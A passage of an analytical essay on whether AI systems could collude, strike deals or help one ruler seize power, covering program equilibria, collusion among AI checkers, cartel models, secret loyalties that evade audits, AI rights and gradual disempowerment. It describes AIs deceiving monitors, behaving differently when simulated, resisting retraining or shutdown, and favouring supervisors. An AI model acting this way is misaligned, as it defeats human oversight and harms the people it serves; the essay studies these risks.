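Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers each simulation receives, so that all the branches stop at the same depth. If the programs also share one public sequence of random numbers, they can reach nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of these outcomes. A member that cheats rarely and at random might look guilty in one punisher's simulation and innocent in another's, and the punishers would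 then fail to act together.

### Applying the results to neural networks

Barasz and colleagues say their theorems do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and warn that the computations might be too long to carry out.

Today's AIs come closest to the theory when they are copies. Instances of the same model use identical weights, the numbers set by training, and a computer can check whether two weight files match exactly. The instances normally can't make this check because they receive only text and can't see the weights, so one that claims to be a copy could be lying. Someone with access to the servers would have to confirm the claim, or the AIs would need that access themselves.

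Identical weights do not guarantee identical choices either. An instance working for a buyer has different instructions from one working for a seller, so they are different programs under Tennenholtz's strict test. But a copy can predict another copy with fairly little computation by working out what it would do with the other's instructions. Cooperation through inspection is therefore easiest among copies of one model.

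Different models are much harder to inspect. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. They prefer simulation partly because it only requires running the other program. But to do this, an AI would need enough computing power for repeated runs and its rival's weights, which companies have reason to keep secret. The rival would also have to behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game. If it could recognise a simulation, it might cooperate there and defect in the real game, and the calculation in favour of cooperation would no longer hold.

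Cooper and colleagues also suggest treating the prompts people give to language models as the programs. Researchers can test this setup directly. Both people and AIs can read prompts far more easily than weights, but what a model does with a prompt still depends on its weights.

Programs may be able to cooperate without proving that the other is certain to cooperate. In a version of FairBot by Critch and colleagues, each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent if q is 0.95 but only 20 per cent if q is 0.6. The programs still have to prove the claim about probability. Critch and colleagues expect capable general reasoners to meet the theorem's conditions, which include being able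 to reason about how they reach their own beliefs. Oesterheld and Filan both see the proofs more as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent, and nobody has shown that the judgements of neural networks obey anything like Löb's theorem.

If AIs learn to read each other, people may be able to use the same tools, especially if the tools produce formal proofs. A proof can take enormous effort to find, but a simple program can check it line by line. An AI that could prove to another AI that it will keep a deal could give people the same proof. People would need access to the AI's code and would have to understand the statement it had proved. AIs that predicted one another by intuition, or by resemblance to themselves, would have no proof to give people.

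People could not join the AIs' deals just by reading the AIs' code, because FairBot cooperates only with players whose cooperation it can prove, and people have no source code. Institutions are partly readable. Critch and colleagues point out that one company can read another's bylaws, and they imagine two institutions inspecting each other's rules, culture and staff until each knows the other will cooperate. People can also appoint a program to act for them, as the town did with its controller. In Tennenholtz's original game, the players are the programmers, and the programs carry out their instructions. So people are shut out only if they can't write or choose a program that both they and the AIs trust. For simple commitments, such as cutting off a power supply, people may not need advanced AI.

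### Deals without mutual inspection

AIs that can't inspect each other could still cooperate in some of the ways people do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several, including playing the same game repeatedly, linking it to other games, and using outside rewards or penalties to change the payoffs.

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability d that they will play another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − d), which is 3 in each round. Defecting at once is worth 4 + d/(1 − d), which is 4 in the first round and 1 in each later one. Cooperation is at least as good if d is 1/3 or more. People can also use the threat of later punishment with AIs. The players have to recognise each other from one round to the next, so an AI that could return under a new name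 would escape punishment.

Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation if one betrayal can end the game, as when an AI disarms and its partner then seizes everything. The partners can reduce this danger by moving in small steps. For example, they could transfer their resources one section at a time to a jointly built successor of the kind Dai described.

Suppose A and B hold 100 units each, and the successor will divide whatever it receives equally between their goals. Each AI also gains 10 units once the transfer is complete, because it no longer has to maintain defences. If both are supposed to transfer everything at once but A secretly keeps its 100, A ends up with its own 100 plus half of B's. That total of 150 is more than the 110 it would get by being honest.

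Now suppose they transfer 5 units each at a time and stop if either withholds an instalment. An AI that withholds one keeps 5 units but loses its half of them in the successor, for a net gain of 2.5. It also gives up the final 10, so it loses more than it gains by cheating at any stage. The same is true for any instalment below 20 units.

If the AIs received the benefit gradually, at 0.5 per instalment, either would gain by withholding the last instalment. Expecting this, each would withhold the one before it, and so on back to the first, so the deal would fail. The successor might prevent this by punishing cheating once it held more than either of its makers.

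Hidden resources are another problem. If A conceals 30 units and appears to have handed over everything it owed, it gains 15 and still receives the final 10. An AI that trades in small steps therefore has to count what the other AI owns instead of reading its mind. People have experience counting weapons and factories under arms treaties, and might be better at auditing an AI's chips and power supply than at reading its weights. They could also make staged deals with AIs, as long as they still had something the AIs wanted and could withhold the next instalment.

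## The argument that AIs would not unite against people

AIs that can make deals with one another might still make deals with people, or might not reach any agreement. Drexler thinks people can deliberately prevent AIs from agreeing.

### Diversity and opposed roles

A laboratory that wanted honest answers from superhuman AIs it didn't trust could have some of them check the others, but they might all agree to deceive it. Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* answers that the people who build such a system decide how many AIs take part, what each one knows and which others it can talk to, so they can choose conditions that make collusion hard. He repeated this answer in a 2022 post and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

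| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of AIs** | Few | Many |
| **Defectors** | The plot can succeed without everyone | One defector ruins the plot |
| **Similarity** | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| **Communication** | Any AI can reach any other | Messages pass through a few fixed channels |
| **Decisions** | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
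| **Knowledge** | Everyone understands the situation and knows that the others do | Each AI lacks facts it would need for a plot |

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to want the conditions in the right-hand column. A company that needs a good design will ask several AIs for proposals and ask others to find faults in them. In his 2025 version, people choose between the plans, specialised AIs carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and other AIs report to people on budgets and deadlines.

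Having many AIs helps only if they differ. Suppose twenty AIs review a rigged design and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the twenty are copies of one model with the same instructions and information, they may all report it or all stay silent, and the probability is then only 5 per cent. Drexler accepts that for some purposes a system has to treat copies as a single source of information.

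Regulators encourage informers by rewarding them. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes giving immunity to the first AI that reports a plot and smaller benefits to those that report later. It also suggests adding AIs whose goal is to inform on the others. But punishing the other AIs in a plot is difficult, because investigators may be unable to tell which AI caused a joint outcome, and a developer can change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name.

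Yudkowsky replied to Drexler in 2022 that if twenty entities far smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to stop them. Without exchanging any messages, each AI could consider the range of AIs it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and join in if the estimate is high enough. Drexler answers that AIs able to infer this much would also infer that some of the others are judges and rivals with different knowledge, which makes joining a plot risky.

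Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about what Drexler has to show. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. Yudkowsky agrees that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but doubts that anyone could produce a useful set of this kind with present training methods. He also thinks it is dangerous to have AIs look for deception in other AIs, because they would have to think about deception. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about an engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to think about minds.

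Drexler proposes that people use AIs they can keep apart from one another to design and plan defences. People could build these defences while they still control most physical resources, and the defences would limit what stronger AIs could do later.

Drexler's conditions are realistic inside a system that one organisation runs. Across the whole internet, nobody decides which AIs may talk to each other, and models from different companies learn from much the same text. Many plots also don't need every AI to join, so each additional AI is a possible recruit as well as a possible informer. One commenter told Drexler that dictators keep their inner circles small for this reason. His argument therefore shows how a careful laboratory could keep its own AIs divided, but gives little reason to expect that AIs in the wider economy will stay divided without such efforts.

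### How large a cartel can grow

Economists have a formula for how group size affects cooperation among firms. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers n firms that sell the same product at the same cost and set prices repeatedly. If all of them charge a high price, they share a profit of π in each round, so each gets π/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns all of π once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

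The choice depends on the discount factor δ, which is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth to the firm now. Keeping to the high price is worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)].

This is at least π, the gain from cheating, if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.95 for twenty. If firms discount the future only because of interest, a cartel of two survives any interest rate up to 100 per cent per round, while a cartel of twenty needs a rate below about 5.3 per cent.

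In the formula, a discount factor just above the threshold works as well as one far above it. With people, the size of the gap seems to matter. In experiments with pairs of sellers, the economist Lisa Bruttel found that a higher threshold made price-fixing less likely.

The threshold does little to prevent AIs from colluding, because they can react so quickly. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, firms that set prices once a year can sustain a cartel of up to 21 members. If they set prices daily, the limit is about 7,500, because a cheat gets only one day of extra profit before the others respond. Slow detection would lower the limit again. Large groups also find it harder to agree on a price, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory cannot predict which industries will have a cartel.

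Binding commitments would remove the threshold, which exists only because a firm can cheat for one round before the others notice. If the firms could merge, or submit programs that read one another before choosing a price, a firm that cheated would face low prices at once and earn nothing. A firm that kept to the high price would still earn π/n, so the cartel would hold for any number of members, even if they cared nothing about the future. The members would still have to agree on how to divide the profit, and a seller outside the cartel could still undercut them.

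### A human who breaks ranks

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proves that a single human seller can undo high prices. In its model, N sellers repeatedly choose a price between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. At first, AIs set every price, and no AI can gain noticeably by changing its strategy. Then one seller stops using its AI and sets prices by hand. The model assumes this person does about as well over time as if they had picked the best fixed price at the start.

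In the simplest case, every AI charges 1 until somebody undercuts, and charges 1/N from then on. An AI that keeps charging 1 earns 1/N in each round. After undercutting once, it could earn no more than about 1/N per round, so it has almost nothing to gain. The human undercuts anyway, then learns to charge just under 1/N and wins every sale. With twenty sellers, the price falls from 1 to about 0.05.

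More elaborate threats can keep the price higher. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which it falls only to

(1 + ln N)/N,

which is about 0.20 for twenty sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. They prove that, apart from a constant factor, no other set of threats does better if the human was earning no more than the median seller. If the highest earner breaks ranks instead, the price can stay close to 1, because the other AIs may be threatening one another and leaving that seller alone.

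The price can also stay close to 1 if the AIs know who has defected and can change their strategies in response. Very capable AIs could probably do this, so a single human is least likely to succeed against the AIs that worry Yudkowsky. Larger numbers of humans are more effective. With M humans, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1) whatever the AIs do. This limit is 0.41 for three humans and 0.09 for five.

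In this market, one seller can serve every customer, and some kinds of power are similar. One honest auditor can publish the evidence of a plot for everyone to read, and one independent electricity company with enough capacity can supply a town that the others have cut off. Military force is different, since an army with 5 per cent of the weapons can't replace the other 95 per cent. The AIs in the model also have no way to attack the human seller or seize the stock. The result therefore applies to politics only where one defector can supply what everybody needs and the others can't prevent it.

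### Law among AIs

Hanson is optimistic because AIs may need law to deal with each other. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to respect property, but not to share their values or want their skills. If the law AIs use among themselves also covers people's property, people could live comfortably on what they own. This could work even if, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes, no AI cared about people.

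*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why powerful AIs might keep such a law. Members of the group commit to defending anyone whom others try to rob. To rob a minority, a plotter has to win over members who hold most of the group's power before anybody reports the plot, and everyone the plotter approaches risks punishment for keeping quiet. A successful robbery also sets a precedent. The robbers now belong to a smaller group that has robbed a minority before, and any of them could be the next victim.

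This second reason, fear of setting a precedent, protects people much better when they own little of the economy than when they own most of it. Suppose ten AIs own 9.9 per cent of everything each and people own the remaining 1 per cent. By robbing people and sharing the proceeds, each AI would raise its share to 10 per cent. If the precedent gave it more than a 1 per cent chance of later losing everything, it would be better off leaving people alone. Now suppose people own 90 per cent and each AI owns 1 per cent. The robbery would still leave each AI with 10 per cent, but it would be worthwhile unless the chance of later losing everything was above 90 per cent.

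A clear division between people and AIs would weaken both protections. If every AI expects the others to take its side against people, a plotter has less need to recruit in secret. AIs could also see robbing people as a special case that doesn't threaten them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore advises against separate laws for people and AIs. It favours trade and friendship between people and AIs, and a wide variety of AIs, including mixtures of human and machine.

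Dai objects that AIs able to merge need no law among themselves. This objection is strongest if all of them merge into one. If twenty AIs merged into three, the three would still need a way to settle disputes, but they could plan a takeover more easily than twenty could. AIs that stay separate could also write contracts that protect only AIs.

Even if Hanson is right, his retirees may not be independent centres of power. A retiree who refuses to sell a field keeps it because the AIs enforce the law. If the AIs changed the law, refusing to sell would no longer protect the field.

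### Gradual growth in coordination

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to treating AIs as though they could already coordinate perfectly. Today's AIs can't merge, and he expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, and faster for some AIs than for others. People would see power becoming more concentrated and could pull back if the harms became too great. Barnett thinks people will hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do. On this view, people would never face perfectly united AIs while they were still in charge.

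Critics reply that a gradual process can still end with AIs acting as one agent. The cartel formula also shows how a small improvement can have a large effect. Twenty firms with a discount factor of 0.94 can't keep prices up at all, while at 0.96 they can charge the full monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that the switch is sudden because the example is simple, and that higher discount factors generally allow progressively higher prices. But in the simple market, a regulator who watched only prices would see no change until a cartel was already possible.

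People might not pull back even if they saw the change coming. Companies want AIs that work well together, and a company that limited this ability in its own AIs could lose business to one that did not. Barnett's argument also covers only the period before the handover. If AIs kept getting better at coordinating afterwards, people would have to rely on whatever protections they had set up beforehand.

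Barnett also argues that law and compromise usually cost less than war, even for the strong. That is a reason to compromise only if both sides can trust the agreement, as an example from the discussion of Dai's 2019 essay makes clear. Country A would defeat country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same 90 per cent chance of taking B. If nobody can enforce the result, A attacks anyway when it loses the roll, and B's chance of being conquered rises to

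0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect rival AIs to have trouble reaching bargains. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may fight if they have reason to lie about their strength or can't commit to a bargain. A weaker AI has no reason to give resources to a stronger one that might attack it anyway. This problem makes it harder for AIs to form an alliance, but also harder for people to make peace with a stronger AI through concessions. If AIs solved the problem by inspecting one another and people could not do the same, compromise would become easier only among the AIs.

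### Alliances between people and AIs

The critic of Yudkowsky thought an AI might side with people as easily as with another AI, and expected such an alliance to start with AIs that training had partly aligned. For example, one AI might want to keep people alive without pleasure, while another might want to keep them alive with far more pleasure than they have now. The two could compromise by keeping people alive and leaving their pleasures as they are. Because different AIs probably have different faults, the group could be better for people than any one of its members.

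Another commenter still pictured the AIs killing everyone at once and dividing up the universe. The only difference, in this view, was that people might have liked a little of what the AIs built. The critic answered that some AI designs would not kill people, but did not expect people to stay in charge. People might survive under a friendly coalition, as Hanson's retirees might under a shared law, but be unable to refuse the coalition's demands.

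If AIs don't care about people, people would need to offer them an incentive to cooperate. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), the law professor Peter Salib describes his work with Goldstein on AIs whose goals only partly overlap with people's. If the law treats such an AI as a company's property, the company gains by aligning the AI more closely with the company's wishes. The company therefore has a reason to retrain the AI or switch it off, which gives the AI a reason to resist.

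Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs legal rights, including rights to own property and make contracts. An AI with savings and steady customers would lose both in a failed revolt. People could also offer AIs electricity, chips, repairs, and courts to settle disputes between AIs that distrust each other. An AI that helped overthrow people would then have to live with other AIs that had just betrayed their human partners.

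These offers are worth most while AIs still depend on people. Once AIs can run the power stations and chip factories, people have less to sell. An AI also has to believe that a later government will not take its property back.

Property rights for AIs could also slowly erode human power. If AIs began with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 per cent a year while people's grew by 3 per cent, AIs would own half of it after about 30 years without breaking any law. These growth rates are only illustrative, but AIs' share would rise whenever their wealth grew faster than people's.

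Potential allies are also the main reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude, in *The Polarity Problem*, that people are probably safer with several AIs than with one. In their example, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of twenty AIs is aligned is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if all twenty came from the same flawed training method, they might be either all aligned or all misaligned, in which case the chance of having an ally would be 10 per cent, the same as with a single AI.

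With a better training method, independence could become a disadvantage. Suppose the method works 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all twenty AIs are aligned is then 90 per cent if they succeed or fail together, but only about 12 per cent if they are independent. Which case is safer depends on whether one misaligned AI could do great harm before the others stopped it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge part of this difficulty when they note that a more varied population of AIs may be harder to align with a single method.

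One aligned AI among twenty may also be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people need a critical mass of aligned AIs, or a place in a wider coalition. If two of twenty equally powerful AIs side with people, and people have as much power as one AI, their side has about 14 per cent of the total power. It would need to win over at least eight of the other eighteen AIs to hold a majority.

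Offers that persuade AIs to side with people would come from particular governments and companies, because humanity as a whole has no shared funds and doesn't sign contracts. An AI that accepted a company's offer would add to that company's power, and the company could use that power against other people as well as hostile AIs.

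## How many AIs can answer to few people, and one AI to many

If the AIs never collude and each follows its instructions, the number of people or groups with independent power depends on who gives the instructions and who can replace or cut off those who give them.

### One owner, many AIs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end rulers' dependence on human cooperation even in established democracies. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to that person alone.

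Suppose an unlawful order needs 1,000 soldiers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If 1,000 copies of one model receive the order and reason about it in the same way, they make one decision between them, and the chance that all obey is 99 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so the difference is smaller in practice. Shared reasoning can also work in people's favour, because if the model refuses, the whole force refuses.

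Much therefore depends on what developers train a model to refuse. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks for it. But their constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and whoever controls training could produce a version without this rule.

The conditions for a coup of this kind are hard to meet. The AIs must be able to do the work of the people they replace, and institutions must already have given them weapons or administrative powers. The AIs must also obey the leader over the law, and people outside the leader's command must lack the force to reverse the result.

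Having several providers could make the last condition harder to meet. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This helps less if every provider's systems take orders from the same commander. A plotter may not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

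The plotter also takes a serious risk. With no human staff left to check the AIs, the plotter has to trust them completely, and misaligned AIs could keep the power they seize. That might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could still go ahead.

AIs may also favour the person they report to when nobody has asked them to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) had eight models advise an invented company whose chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. All the models were told to be objective. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of an investment budget when the company was about to miss the target than when it was about to reach it, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to an outside auditor. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and three of the eight models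 showed no significant effect. Several of the models were already old.

A follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, gives stronger evidence. The looming shortfall increased the cuts by 12.2 points if the chief executive would get the bonus, but by only 4.2 points if a colleague would. The bias is small, but it means an AI working for an institution may favour its supervisor at the institution's expense.

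### Hidden loyalty

An AI has a secret loyalty if its training has disposed it to advance a particular person's interests while it appears to serve its users. If twenty ministries use such a model, control appears to be divided among them, but in a crisis the model may obey that person instead.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how AIs loyal to one person could carry out a coup. The head of an AI company makes a model secretly loyal to them. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on. Eventually an army deploys robots with the same loyalty, which pass its security tests and later turn on the government. If AIs already do most of the company's research, the head needs few accomplices, and there are few human colleagues to notice the plan.

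A secret loyalty would have to survive repeated retraining and testing, and one discovery could expose the whole plot. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open models a hidden loyalty to one politician. Tests from the outside mostly missed it, but checks of the training data found it. Customers usually can't see a model's training data, and a company head who planted a loyalty would have good reason to keep inspectors away from that data.

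Buying AI systems from several developers can make an army safer or less safe. Suppose an army uses five developers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of supplying systems with a hidden loyalty. If a plotter needs all five, the danger is negligible. If one is enough, the risk rises from 5 per cent with one supplier to about 23 per cent with five (1 − 0.95⁵). The army can reduce that risk by giving no supplier's systems enough force to win alone.

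### Suppliers, customers and ranked instructions

Suppliers can also have power over their customers openly. A hospital that rents an AI service depends on a company that can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. If the hospital can manage for ten days without the service but needs sixty to move to another, it will probably have to accept the company's terms. It could avoid this by running its own copy of a model whose weights are public, though it would still need a chip supplier.

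The supplier also decides whose instructions the AI follows when instructions conflict. Under Anthropic's constitution, Anthropic sets the outer limits on Claude's behaviour. An operator, such as an airline that uses Claude to answer customers' questions, can adjust that behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further where the operator allows.

| Conflict | What Claude is meant to do |
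|---|---|
| The airline restricts Claude to flights, and a customer asks for tax advice. | Follow the airline, but tell the customer that it can't help with this here. |
| A customer asks Claude to ignore the airline's restrictions. | Follow the airline. |
| The airline tells Claude to pass itself off as human to a customer who sincerely asks. | Refuse, because operators can't turn Claude against users. |
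| The airline asks for something that Anthropic's rules forbid. | Follow Anthropic. |
| Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical. | Refuse, but without resisting shutdown or retraining. |

The highest authority over Claude belongs to Anthropic's official decision-making process, not to any employee. Claude is meant to doubt unverified messages that appear to come from Anthropic. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or is training it without authorisation, it is supposed to stop helping and become passive.

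Users count as principals, but their protections come from a document that Anthropic can rewrite on its own. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make amendments difficult, because the document is at best a second draft. That is a good reason to let Anthropic correct mistakes quickly, but users still have no vote on what counts as a mistake.

The legal scholar Yuval Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Claude's constitution leaves unclear how its loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers investigating the company, or to users who want to compare the company with competitors. The constitution asks Claude to be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else, but it also allows Claude to consider harm to the company, and users can't see how Claude weighs the two.

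A million people who use Claude to plan their holidays are a million principals, but none of them can have it do something Anthropic forbids. Their independence comes mostly from being able to leave. The number of developers therefore matters, because someone who can switch to a rival within a day is bound only by the limits both companies share.

### Governments and developers

Competing developers may end up with the same limits if one government can pressure them all. In 2026 the US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the department argued limited access endangered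 national security and the lives of service members.

In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If every developer accepts such a clause, the government can use all their models for anything it considers lawful, and differences between the developers' principles no longer restrain it.

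Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February. In early March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, jeopardizing a $200 million contract. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes the authority the department used as normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Shortly before, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. That would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat.

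A federal judge blocked one of the department's designations in August. In September, an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The dispute does not show that the government can command American developers. Anthropic kept its two exclusions, though it lost a customer. A company that earned most of its income from the military or its contractors might have had to give in. The government also depended on Anthropic. Its removal order allowed up to 180 days, which suggests that even a very rich customer may need months to replace an AI service.

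Competition can make a developer's refusal less effective. Suppose five companies could do a job, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing it on principle, independently of the others. A government then has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that will accept (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20 per cent if there were only one company. One developer can give a government what all the others have refused to provide, much as one seller in the pricing model of Collina and colleagues can bring prices down for every buyer by breaking ranks.

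### One AI with many owners

A single AI can also answer to several independent human powers, as when six states govern it under a treaty. Whether the arrangement preserves their independence depends on how they make decisions and what happens if one of them cheats.

Shares of ownership are a poor guide to control. Suppose three companies own 50, 49 and 1 per cent of an AI, and a decision needs more than half of the votes. The largest owner can block any decision, and can pass one with the support of either of the others. The companies with 49 and 1 per cent therefore have equal voting power.

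The number of votes required also matters. If all six states must agree, any one of them can veto every decision and leave the AI unable to act. If four votes are enough, any three states can block a decision, and any four can turn the AI against the other two. The states could require four votes for routine work and all six for retraining the AI or using it militarily.

Without enforcement, these rules are only promises. One safeguard is to encrypt the AI's weights and divide the key among the owners using a method called secret sharing. To require two owners to decrypt the weights, a trusted procedure draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each owner one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key because a line through it could cross the axis at any value. To require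 four owners, the procedure uses a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine.

Secret sharing protects the weights in storage, but the computer that runs the AI has to decrypt them. If that computer is in one state's data centre, the host could copy the weights, lock out the other five and retrain the AI to obey it alone. The owners could use chips that decrypt the weights internally and run only software that all of them have approved. They could also spread the hardware across several countries so that no state holds a complete working system. Both measures work only if inspectors can find hidden computers and altered chips.

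Each state could also have a switch that cuts the AI off. But if the AI runs every state's hospitals and power grids, a state that uses its switch also hurts itself, and a state that cheats may bet that no other will use theirs. To keep their vetoes, the other five need some power that doesn't depend on the shared AI, such as armed forces, food and energy supplies, or AIs of their own. Joint ownership is therefore better at preserving states' existing independence than at creating it.

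### Principals in name only

Somebody is in command in all the cases so far, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society without a coup or a conspiracy among AIs.

Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, the second reason weakens. Suppose half of a country's workers go on strike. If people do all the work, output falls by half. If AIs do 95 per cent of it, output falls by 2.5 per cent. Workers still have the right to strike, but a government or an employer can ignore them.

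People's votes and purchases can then lose influence too. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less need to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. These losses of influence reinforce one another, because AI-run businesses can lobby for favourable laws while AI-made culture persuades people that handing over decisions is sensible. In the end, people may still own the companies and hold public office, but their instructions make little difference to what the AIs do.

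In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts much of this but thinks the power would go to other people. Davidson points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to those who own capital, and a small part of humanity owns much of it. Perhaps a few dozen people would be in charge of the leading states and AI companies. If their AI advisers were aligned, they would truthfully warn these people that they were losing control, and such a small group could probably agree to stop it. Davidson guesses that if technical alignment is solved, the chance of everyone still losing power is about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

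Kulveit replied that people nominally in charge of a large institution often serve it more than they control it. The British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how it is spent. If a government's AIs are aligned to the government as an institution, its leaders might do little more than approve the AIs' proposals. If the AIs in a republic obey the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the state itself to fight that change. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a century and left AIs in charge afterwards.

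The example of the king can also count against Kulveit. As another commenter pointed out, English kings lost power through rebellions, an execution and the fear of more, rather than through a quiet drift. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises gradual scenarios for including the feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but leaving out the resistance that could slow or reverse it. But Parliament could resist the king because it had soldiers and money. People whose work nobody needs would have less to resist with, so they would have to act early, while the change still looked mild.

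Both sides expect most people to lose influence unless something prevents it, but they disagree about whether a few leaders would keep theirs. If leaders of rival states did, several independent human powers could remain, but far fewer than today.

### How each mechanism would show itself

| Mechanism | Likely signs |
|---|---|
| One owner commands many AIs | Orders to systems from different developers trace back to one office, and no remaining human employee could stop an order by refusing it. |
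| Hidden loyalty | Customers with opposed interests receive advice that favours the same outsider, and the developer keeps inspectors away from the training data. |
| Dependence on a supplier | Customers accept terms they had rejected once the supplier threatens to withdraw the service. |
| One government commands rival developers | Competitors drop the same restriction soon after an official demand, although their stated principles differ. |
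| One owner seizes a shared AI | The AI carries out an action that another owner has vetoed, or the host turns inspectors away. |
| Principals in name only | Officials approve nearly everything their AIs propose, and the few rejections do not change what happens. |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Officials may approve nearly every proposal because the proposals are good, so what happens after a rejection is more informative than the approval rate. Rival developers may change a rule together because they all learned of the same danger.

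If copies of a model in twenty ministries suddenly acted together against their users, they would look like they were conspiring with each other, even if they were all secretly obeying one person. To tell the difference, investigators would need to examine how the developer trained the model as well as the messages the copies had exchanged.

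## Historical comparisons and written scenarios

Nobody has yet seen powerful AIs divide the world among themselves or help one ruler take it, so people who want to know how either might happen have turned to history and to detailed scenarios of the future. Both can show that each step on a path could follow from the one before, but not how likely the path is. Estimating that from history would also require counting the failed conquests and broken alliances that few people remember. In a scenario, every added detail makes the whole less probable. If there are ten turning points, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going as written when the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten do is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰).

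### Small forces and divided opponents

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, described three conquests by small Iberian forces in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, and made the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru with 168 soldiers during an Inca civil war, took the emperor hostage and later ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 soldiers and used local conflicts to seize ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

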